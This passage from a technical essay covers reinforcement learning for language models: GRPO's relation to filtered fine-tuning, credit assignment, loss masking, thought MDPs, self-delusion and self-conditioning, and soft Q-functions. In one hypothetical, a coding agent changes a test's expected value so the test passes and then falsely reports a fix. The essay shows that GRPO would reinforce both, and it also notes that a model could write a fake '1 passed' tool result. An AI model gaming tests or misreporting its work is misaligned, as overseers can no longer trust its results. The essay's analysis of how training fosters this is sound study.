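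PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy moves from the one that produced the samples. They compute the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and a sample stops affecting the update once this ratio passes a limit, such as 1.2 for a good sample or 0.8 for a bad one. GRPO usually applies this clipping to each token separately, but *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) writes it with one ratio for the whole response. If each of 500 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, no token comes near the limit, but the ratio for the response is 1.65. Opposite changes can also cancel, so two tokens can pass their limits while the response's ratio stays at 1.

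Liu and colleagues derive their CPGD method for whole responses but clip per token in practice. In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, clipping affected only about 1% of the ratios, but two methods without clipping ended up exploiting a reward for correct formatting by producing trivial outputs, such as just the marker that opens a block of reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not compare clipping per token with clipping per response.

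The unit of action also matters for exploration, in which the model tries something new. A higher temperature makes single tokens more random, but different tokens often have the same effect. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* gives the example of a phone agent tapping different points on the same button. In the paper's method, the model first writes a short strategy at a high temperature, then writes the action at a lower one. It also reads strategies from earlier attempts and tries to improve on them. For the shopping cart, this might produce "subtract the discount from the total" and "discount each item", whereas randomizing tokens would only rename a variable. In the paper's coding environment, the untrained model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training, the model succeeded on 64% of attempts with the best ordinary method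 and 73% with strategies.

### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of training language models retains little of reinforcement learning. The argument starts from two assumptions in DeepSeek's formulation. One is that the state consists only of the prompt and the model's own actions. The other is that the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm spreads it evenly over the tokens.

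Under the assumption about states, nothing unforeseen can happen between the prompt and the end of the response, so the whole response is one arm of a bandit, built token by token. Under the assumption about rewards, no token gets credit for making a good outcome more likely. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the problem is a contextual bandit and that GRPO amounts to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model samples responses, a program checks them, and the model trains on the results.

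They derive the last step from GRPO's objective. They drop the penalty for departing from the reference policy, because other researchers had found that it makes little difference, and assume that no ratio reaches its clipping limit. If every response is either right or wrong, all the right ones for a prompt have the same advantage A⁺ and all the wrong ones have the same advantage A⁻. For G responses oᵢ of length |oᵢ|, with ρᵢₜ as the probability ratio of token t, the objective is then

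J = E[ (1/G) · ( Σ_right (A⁺/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ + Σ_wrong (A⁻/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ ) ]

The gradient raises the log-probabilities of tokens in correct responses and lowers those of tokens in incorrect ones. Apart from the weights, the part for correct responses is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. If a share p of the responses is correct, the weight on each correct response is A⁺ = √((1 − p)/p) and the weight on each incorrect one is A⁻ = −√(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.25, these are 1.73 and −0.58.

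Samineni and colleagues replaced these weights with equal ones for right and wrong responses, and also tried training on only one kind. All versions drew fresh samples from the model as it learned. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by two Qwen2.5 models:

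| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Right and wrong responses, equal weights | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Right responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong responses only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

Equal weighting comes close to GRPO, though it is 5.5 points behind on Countdown with the larger model. It also lowers the probability of the model's wrong responses, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. This makes it a policy gradient with a reward of ½ for right answers and −½ for wrong ones. Training on right responses only, the usual meaning of "filtered supervised fine-tuning", is 18 points behind GRPO in the same Countdown comparison. Policy gradients have the form of weighted log-likelihoods in every MDP, including a robot arm's, so their resemblance to supervised fine-tuning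 doesn't depend on the two assumptions about language models.

The assumption about states is true of plain text generation, so the problem can be described as a bandit. The same is true of any puzzle with a known starting position and moves with predictable results, since a player could choose the whole list of moves at once. Credit for single moves can still be useful in such a puzzle. In Yuan and Xie's Futoshiki experiment, exact information about the merit of each move made a large difference to the model that read lists of moves, although its states consisted only of the starting board and its own actions.

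The assumption about rewards applies to GRPO, not to the MDP, because PPO gives different tokens different credit in the same MDP. On GSM8K, varying the credit made no visible difference. Qwen3-8B scored 91.8% with PPO, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with equal weights. For short problems, Samineni and colleagues are therefore right that finer credit adds little in practice.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that giving every token equal credit is less crude than it looks. To compute the gradient for a late token, the training program follows the network's attention connections back to its calculations at earlier tokens. It adjusts those calculations according to how they affected the later text. In a simplified version of the problem with continuous actions, they prove that this signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function.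 With real tokens, the signal omits the effect of a calculation on which token the software drew. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token. The approximation is therefore least reliable where credit matters most, which is where the model had a real choice to make, such as between substitutions in the example above.

Experiments can also test how much of GRPO's success comes from filtering. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on counting problems whose answer is a single whole number, using either GRPO or fine-tuning on correct responses from the original model. With the same 100 problems and 19,200 samples, GRPO solved 78.8% of the test problems and fine-tuning 69.6%, compared with 67.3% before training. On a selected subset of 73 problems, GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points, and fine-tuning in three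 rounds, with new samples each round, closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from learning from failures, from drawing new samples 300 times instead of three, or from other differences between the training setups.

Chaudhry points out that this doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose versions also drew new samples at every step. One of Chaudhry's results supports their suspicion that training mostly refines abilities the model already has. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO versions solved about 96%. But the coding experiment with strategies exceeded what the untrained model achieved in 2,048 attempts, so this limit probably depends on how the model explores.

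Samineni and colleagues also suggest why responses get longer during training, which others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. The objective divides each response's advantage by its length, so a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In the example with four responses, a wrong response of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. Among right responses, the division favours short ones. In their Countdown run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, right responses grew only slightly longer, while wrong ones first shortened and then became much longer. When they trained only on right responses, lengths hardly changed.

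This is good evidence that length alone doesn't show better reasoning, but dividing by response length can't be the only cause of the growth. Chaudhry used a version of GRPO without that division, and the outputs still grew. The share that reached the 4,352-token limit rose from 4.3% to 8.7% on the test problems, and from 13% to 47.5% on a harder set.

### What tools change

The assumption about states no longer holds when tool outputs are random, because the text then contains tokens that neither the prompt nor the model's actions determine. For example, a test run might report either of two errors with equal probability, and each might need a different fix. A fixed list of actions repairs the program half the time, while an agent that reads the error message can always repair it. The agent's plan depends on what it learns, and no single string of text can express that plan. The assumption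 still holds for a tool whose output is fully determined by its inputs, if the files are the same at the start of every episode.

Randomness also makes credit harder to assign. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before a web search, and the search engine's reply changes it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The search has an advantage of 0, because the average chance of success afterward is still 0.5, and the change of 0.3 either way is luck. But GRPO may give the same search an advantage of 1.73 in one run and −0.58 in another. Many methods for training agents that use tools keep the same assumption about rewards, since they still use GRPO and spread the credit evenly.

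### Which tokens are actions?

The probability of a whole transcript has factors from both the model and the tools. Its logarithm is

log P(transcript) = Σ log π(model's tokens | text before) + Σ log P(tool outputs | text before, world state)

The tools' probabilities don't depend on the network's weights, so the second sum has a gradient of zero. Training software therefore leaves observation tokens out of the loss, which is called loss masking. The update in Zhou and colleagues' method also covers only the agent's own tokens, conditioned on the history. Observation tokens still affect training, because the model's later tokens depend on them.

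If the software omitted the mask, each successful run would also train the model to write "1 passed" itself after a test command. A failed run would make the model less likely to predict the tool's true output. Neither change follows from the derivation.

The end-of-sequence token is also an action, because the model ends its response by producing it. In an early version of Chaudhry's fine-tuning, the loss did not include this token. The share of validation responses that reached the length limit rose to 36%, and Chaudhry restarted the runs with the token included.

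### Reasoning as an action

Line 2 of the coding agent's transcript, "First find out how it fails", only adds to what the model reads next. It changes no file and earns no reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes such steps with a "thought MDP". At each step, the agent takes either an environment action, as in any MDP, or a thought action, which changes only a separate thought state.

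An optimal policy in a thought MDP provably never thinks. If it took k thought actions before acting, its value would be γᵏ times its value after thinking. It could do better by immediately taking the action it would have chosen after thinking.

This result rests on two assumptions, and it seems at odds with how much reasoning helps language models. The first assumption is a discount below 1. With γ = 1, thinking does not reduce the return, so an optimal policy may think or not. The second is that the policy can have the best action ready in every state, however hard that action is to work out. A real network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to answer a long sum correctly at once.

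Thinking can emerge during learning because the policy is not yet optimal. Hanna and Corrado show that an improvement step replaces an environment action with a thought only if the current policy has a higher value in the new thought state, by enough to outweigh the discount. So it matters what the model can already do before reinforcement learning starts. They asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers, with or without the correct partial sums in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B got 5.1% right without the partial sums and 96.1% with them. At a discount of 0.999 per token, an improvement of this size would outweigh the discount for up to about 2,900 tokens of thinking. But with the partial sums supplied, the model had only the last addition left to do, so the result shows the value of having good reasoning in the context, not that the model would have produced it.

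In a separate experiment, a small network first learned to walk to one corner of a grid after the symbol A and to the opposite corner after B. It was then rewarded for visiting both corners in order. It learned to write A, walk to the first corner, write B and walk to the second. A copy that could not write the symbols learned much more slowly, and networks without the earlier training did not learn the task at all.

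Applying the thought MDP to a language model requires deciding which tokens are thoughts. Hanna and Corrado count a token as a thought if it doesn't affect how the grader evaluates the response. DeepSeek-R1, for example, puts its reasoning between two markers, and the program that checks the answer ignores everything between them. The same tokens would be environment actions if the grader also scored the reasoning or penalized its length. Hanna and Corrado also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is not true if a colleague is working in the same folder.

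If the grader only runs the tests, the coding agent's report in line 9 is a thought by this definition, even though the user reads it and may act on it. The report cannot change the reward, but GRPO gives its tokens the same advantage as the tokens of the edit. If the agent had made the test pass by changing the expected result from 90 to 100 and then reported that it had fixed the program, training would make both the edit and the false report more probable.

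## Telling the agent's own words from evidence

If the coding agent falsely reports that it fixed the program, the report stays in the context, and the model reads it again before answering the user's next question. A careful agent would learn nothing about `cart.py` from its own report. In a POMDP, an observation such as "1 failed" changes the agent's belief state. An action may change the world, but the agent learns nothing new about the world's earlier state by choosing it.

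A language model's own words and the evidence it receives are all tokens in one context, and pretraining teaches the model to draw conclusions from all of them in the same way. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that even a perfect predictor can therefore mistake its own words for evidence about the world once it starts to act, an error they call self-delusion.

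### The prize and the frog

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns from records of many such games, which contain the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that the player opens and o what the player finds:

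P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

As a spectator, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

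This is correct, because the expert always finds the prize.

Now the model plays the game itself. It has no information about the prize, so it draws a box at random from its own predictions, say box 1. The software adds this choice to the context. The model again predicts the prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2, but half the time it finds a frog.

The calculation goes wrong because P(a | θ) describes the expert, and the expert didn't make this choice. The theory of causality has a notation for such cases, the do-operator. The expression do(a) means that something sets the action to a regardless of its usual causes, while the rest of the model stays as it was. A probability Q(a), which is the same for every θ, then replaces P(a | θ). Here Q(a) is 1/2, and it cancels:

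P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The first calculation conditions on the action and the second intervenes on it. They differ because θ is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the expert's choice and the result. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes intervening as dismissing the evidence about θ that the action would otherwise provide.

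Intervening correctly requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a game master waits for the player's choice and then always puts the prize in the chosen box. Even a random choice then finds the prize, so a prediction of 1 is right. The records of the expert's games would be identical in both versions, so the model could not learn which calculation to use from any number of them.

### A delusion that feedback doesn't correct

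In a single round, finding the frog shows that the prediction was wrong, but over many rounds the delusion can outweigh the feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. Their expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time.

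A model that imitates this expert starts with a probability of 0.2 for each arm being the best. It pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 disappear:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08

A model that conditions on its own actions becomes more confident that arm 3 is best after losing with it. Further play doesn't help much, because if arm 1 is the best, the result of a typical pull of arm 3 shifts the odds towards arm 1 by a factor of about 1.7, but the choice to pull it shifts them towards arm 3 by a factor of 6.

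Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds with each method. With conditioning, the agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run and won only five times, mostly pulled arm 2 in another, and found the best arm in the third. With intervention, the agent tried several arms first in all three runs and was mostly pulling the best one by the end.

### Hidden knowledge in ordinary text

People who write text usually know things that the text leaves out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, someone who names an author has usually looked up the name. The model may therefore continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author, and add further claims about him.

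The coding agent could make the same mistake if it wrote "`discount` holds a tenth of the total" before opening `cart.py`. Suppose `discount` is equally likely to hold a tenth of the total or a fixed number, and programmers who make such statements are right 95% of the time. If the model treats its own sentence as a programmer's statement, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to a tenth. The probability should still be 0.5, because the sentence was a guess.

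The error disappears when the expert's choices have no hidden cause. If everything the expert relied on is in the context, the choice provides no further information, and conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. The error also disappears when the context reveals the hidden cause. For example, if the boxes are transparent, the player's choice adds nothing to what everyone can see. Similarly, once the coding agent has read `cart.py`, its earlier guess should no longer matter. Ortega and colleagues expect the worst errors where the observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more.

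Intervening on the model's own words leaves their effects in place. An edit still changes the file, and a sentence still affects what would make sense next. Only the inference from the words back to their causes is invalid. The agent can also learn from the effects of its actions. The earlier shopping cart calculation used only the test result as evidence, not the agent's decision to make the edit.

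### Teaching a model the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that uses an expert. The training program draws a task and shows its hidden part θ to the expert but not to the model. The model predicts the expert's next action, then draws its own action, and the environment responds to the model's action. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training program applies the usual prediction loss to that action. They call this counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action is never carried out. The model also learns to predict the environment's actual responses in the ordinary way, which they call factual teaching.

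In the game with the boxes, the model now opens box 1 equally often whether or not the prize is there. It finds a frog in half of these games and learns to predict the prize with probability 1/2. The same reasoning applies over many rounds. The model's past actions depend on θ only through what it has already observed, so the best predictor learns not to use them as extra evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that a model which minimises both losses, and is flexible enough to do so exactly, arrives at the probabilities for intervention.

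In an older method called DAgger, an expert also says what to do in situations that the learner's own actions led to. DAgger addresses a different problem, which is that a learner predicts poorly in situations the expert never reached. That problem shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion affects even a perfect predictor.

The remedy needs an expert who can respond to the model's own actions, and a recorded expert can't. If the expert in the record opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because its θ may be different. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. Pretraining text consists of recordings, so pretraining alone doesn't provide the remedy.

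They also suggest treating a word the model generates as a different symbol from the same word when it comes from elsewhere. Chat software already marks which turns belong to the assistant, so a network could learn to read its own turns differently. But in supervised fine-tuning, people often write the sample answers in those turns, and these writers may know things that aren't in the prompt. This training can teach the model to treat a confident statement in an assistant's turn as good evidence.

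### How far reinforcement learning supplies the remedy

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own actions and the results depend on the real world, much as in Ortega and colleagues' method. Douglas and colleagues argue that training models on their own outputs removes self-delusion, and they tested this on a small network that played a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches. The correct settings for ten of them are the same in every game, and the other five vary. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock always opens after they set the switches. The network learned the ten fixed settings, guessed the rest, and predicted that the lock would open.

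Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and the true results, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, which is reasonable because the training gave it no new information about the five hidden positions.

This network learned to predict whether the lock had opened, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model usually leaves the observation tokens out of the loss. It therefore corrects self-delusion only where the model's own words affect the reward. Suppose a model plays the game with the boxes for a reward of 1 per prize, and writes "The prize must be in here" after each choice. The sentence appears in both successful and failed games, so the updates to its probability cancel on average. A developer who kept only the successful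 games for fine-tuning would make the sentence more probable, because it was always true in those games.

The grader has to score the sentence itself against the contents of the box. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the grader does part of the expert's job, since it has access to θ. If the grader can't check the claim and scores confident answers higher, training can strengthen the habit. A critic that learns values from the model's own games would reach the correct estimate of 1/2, but that estimate is in the critic and doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes.

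### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's own words can also mislead it when nothing is hidden. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With 99% accuracy on every turn, this would have taken about 69 turns.

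Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any decline had to come from the length of the context. Larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect.

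When the artificial history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and even the largest models were susceptible to it.

Removing older turns from the context helped, which fits the experiments with shortened contexts described earlier. This was possible here because the task requires only the latest total. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but their checks filled up the context. Qwen3 models made arithmetic errors during the checks.

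Reasoning before each answer worked best. Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Step-by-step prompting without this training did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that reinforcement learning may have made these models more likely to solve the task than to continue the pattern in the text. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

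A related test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, all with reasoning. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six.

The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. These estimates are rough, and an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't think of a better one.

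### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Later work shows that reasoning isn't a complete cure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models a problem together with an incorrect solution by another model or an earlier attempt of their own. The prompt told them to check the draft before solving the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

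| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 |

On some of the other competition sets, the strongest models lost no accuracy. Most other models still lost accuracy when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. Accuracy could also be lower when a model recognised the error itself. GPT-OSS-20B solved 51.9% of problems from the 2024 competition without a draft, but only 28.5% in the attempts where it had correctly rejected the draft. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were.

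The two sets of results are compatible. In the running sum, the earlier answers were bare numbers, and a model could ignore them and add up the words again. Cheng and colleagues' models had to read a full argument closely enough to judge it, and parts of that argument could then shape their own. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after rejecting a draft raised its score on the 2024 problems from 17.5% to 40.6% when it was given a wrong draft. The gains on other problem sets were smaller, and the fine-tuned model made less use of correct drafts.

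*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also finds that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often and scored 58.4%, compared with 54.1% for reasoning models.

### A counter that follows its own history

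*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up Sinha and colleagues' work with a task that tracks several abilities separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared before. In twenty runs, the model never miscounted the records.

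Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter went wrong in all twenty runs, while errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase. A block listing the codes seen so far, meant to help, also broke the counter in all twenty runs.

In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own counter values to 10 more than the true number. All twenty runs continued from the wrong value, and none had corrected it 16 to 20 records later. When a reminder of the true value preceded each later record, all twenty returned to the correct count within two records. The reminder also protected the counter from the irrelevant text. No run with the reminder made a counter error in 200 records, compared with fifteen of twenty without it and nineteen of twenty when neutral text of the same length replaced it. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable.

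The reminders came from a program that had access to the true count, and Serval tested only one family of models without reasoning. But the experiment shows why a language model can't just ignore its own words. An ideal reasoner could recount the records in the context each time, so the previous counter value would give it no new information. A network has limited computation per token, so it reuses results it has already written. When one of those results is wrong, the model needs a reason to recompute it or a correct value from outside.

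### Is self-conditioning a form of self-delusion?

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact, such as the position of the prize. In the running sum, the dictionary and all the words are in the context, so the correct total isn't hidden. But the kind of writer that produced the text is still uncertain. Douglas and colleagues point out that a predictor also treats actions as evidence about who is acting, and this could explain self-conditioning.

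Suppose 90% of the writers in the training data are careful and make errors in 1% of their sums, while 10% are careless and make errors in half of them. The chance of an error in a writer's first sum is about 6%. After one error, there is an 85% chance that the writer is careless, and the chance of another error rises to about 43%. This is a good prediction about an unknown writer, but a model that draws its own next answer from it will make errors about 43% of the time, even if it can do the sum. If the first error were treated as an intervention rather than as evidence about the writer, the chance of another error would stay at about 6%.

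This has the same mathematical form as self-delusion, with the writer's carefulness in place of the prize. The consequences differ because the frog contradicts the model's prediction, whereas a model that predicts its own errors makes the prediction come true. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained to continue text in the most likely way follow errors with more errors, and that larger models are better at this.

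Simple copying would explain many of the experiments' results, so they don't establish that models infer a careless writer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into a model's earlier turns. After five such turns, between 65% and 94% of the wrong answers from seven small models repeated the planted one, although each question had three wrong options. The models' answers also became less varied, even when the planted answers were correct.

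A model that distinguished its own words from evidence should be swayed less by its own earlier errors than by a user's, because the user may know something the model doesn't. Nam and colleagues found little sign of this. On geometry problems, the accuracy of three commercial models fell by an average of 39% when a user suggested a wrong answer and by 37% when one appeared in the assistant's earlier turns. On controversial claims, the models switched sides in 18% of responses after a user took the opposite view and in 28% after an earlier assistant turn had done so.

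These earlier turns were planted, and a model might respond differently to text it wrote itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests this with Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems. Authorship again made little difference. When a wrong final answer followed correct steps, the model adopted that answer in 69% of cases if it had written the steps itself and in 63% if someone else had.

Self-conditioning therefore resembles self-delusion and may sometimes be the same error, but it also occurs in cases that copying or a faulty stored value is enough to explain. The difference matters in practice because a model can correct a running total with more computation, but it cannot find out which closed box has the prize by reasoning. At most, reasoning can remind it that its choice was a guess.

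Nam and colleagues' remedy is similar to counterfactual teaching. They planted wrong answers in the training prompts and rewarded the model for answering correctly, so it learned that an earlier answer may have nothing to do with the truth. On three social reasoning tests with three planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B averaged 45.8% before training, 47.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.2% after training with planted errors. Neither kind of training made a difference to this model on logic and science questions.

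Ordinary reinforcement learning probably did little because its prompts contained no earlier mistakes, so the model had no practice at recovering from them. Even the new method brought only limited gains when models had to correct their own real mistakes, which tend to occur on questions they find difficult. Ignoring the first answer doesn't make those questions easier.

### One model as agent and environment

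A language model can also take over parts of the environment. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, describe one network as policy, transition function and reward function at once. It is the policy of the token-level MDP, and it can simulate whole episodes by itself because the transition only appends its own token. For the reward, Xu and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its own token:

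R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Every update to the policy therefore also changes the reward, which in standard theory is outside the agent's control.

Their method still learns from people, who compare two responses A and B to the same prompt. The network's prediction of how often people prefer A is

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

and training brings this prediction closer to the choices people actually make. In their smallest example, there are only two possible responses. The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, while two thirds of people prefer the first. The new method moves the model to 2/3 and 1/3. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes it choose the majority's favourite nearly every time, and a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy merely keeps it near 0.77.

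If one network is both policy and reward function, its probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23 for the two responses are optimal only when the reward includes a bonus for randomness. Without that bonus, a policy that maximised the reward would always give the first response, because its reward is −0.26 (the logarithm of 0.77) and the second's is −1.47 (the logarithm of 0.23). The experiments were also very small, with a vocabulary of two tokens and simulated people.

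The prompts and the people's choices still come from outside the network. Without those choices, the reward would contain no information about what people want. A model that gives "Maxwell" a high probability would reward itself for writing it, whether or not Maxwell wrote the paper. One network can therefore serve as policy, simulator and reward function, but evidence still has to come from something the network doesn't generate.

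For the coding agent, that includes the files and the test program, which the network can also imitate. If the harness failed to stop the model after line 7, the model would write line 8 itself, quite possibly "1 passed". Nobody could distinguish this from a real result by reading the transcript, although only a real result depends on what is in `cart.py`. The harness can distinguish them because it tracks which tokens the tool returned. Training software already uses the same information to mask those tokens.

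## The Q-function: what the model's logits can and cannot mean

A Q-function gives a number to every action in a state, and a language model gives a logit to every possible next token. *From r to Q: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that these can be the same numbers. If that were true in the ordinary sense, a model would contain an estimate of the future reward of each token and would not need a critic. The mathematics is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the subtitle suggests.

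### A reward with a penalty

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a charge for leaving the reference policy π_ref. For token a in state s, the charge is β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)), where the developer chooses the weight β. It is positive when the model has made the token more probable than it was. Training maximises the expected reward minus the charges:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − β Σₜ log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) ]

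The best policy is easiest to find at the last token, where Q(s, a) is just the reward for a. The policy there should maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) · [ Q(s, a) − β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) ]

To solve this, define

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Substituting these into the sum gives V(s) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, and V(s) is the most any policy can achieve from s.

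At earlier tokens, an action is worth its own reward plus the most the model can achieve afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), with V = 0 after the end of the text

This is the soft Bellman equation. Solving it backwards from the ends of the texts gives the soft Q-function for every state and action. This function is the expected future reward of an action when departures from the reference policy are also penalized. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the soft value V lies between the average and the maximum of the Q-values, approaching the average when β is large and the maximum when β is close to zero.

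Taking logarithms of π* shows that the optimal model's logits are, up to a constant, the reference model's logits plus Q/β. A token can therefore have a high logit because it leads to reward, or only because the reference model often writes it. Rafailov and colleagues include the term β log π_ref(a | s) in Q, which makes the policy a softmax of Q with temperature β.

If a whole response counts as one action, the penalised optimum is π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the token probabilities from this formula by summing over all possible continuations of each token. The resulting policy is the same, so for plain text, treating each token as an action instead doesn't change the optimum.

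### An example with two tokens

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each either a or b, and the reference policy chooses between a and b with equal probability. The reward is 1 for aa, 0 for ab, and 0.6 for ba and bb.

After b, the second token makes no difference, so V(b) is 0.6 for every β. After a, V(a) = β log(½·exp(1/β) + ½), which is 0.717 for β = 0.5. The probability of starting with a is then 1/(1 + exp((0.6 − 0.717)/0.5)), or 0.558.

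| β | V(a) | V(b) | Chance of starting with a | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.6 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.6 | 0.558 | 0.492 | 0.067 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.6 | 0.495 | 0.308 | 0.187 | 0.252 | 0.252 |

With a random second token, starting with *a* earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for starting with *b*. When the penalty is low, the model can follow *a* with another *a* nearly every time, so *a* is the better start. With β = 2, the penalty for steering the second token is too large, and *b* is slightly better. The preferred first token changes at a β of about 1.2, although the rewards stay the same.

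The optimal policy is also a distribution over texts. With β = 0.5, it writes something other than the best text about half the time. With β = 2, aa is still the most probable text, but picking the most probable token at each step gives b first and so never produces aa.

### From Q back to the reward

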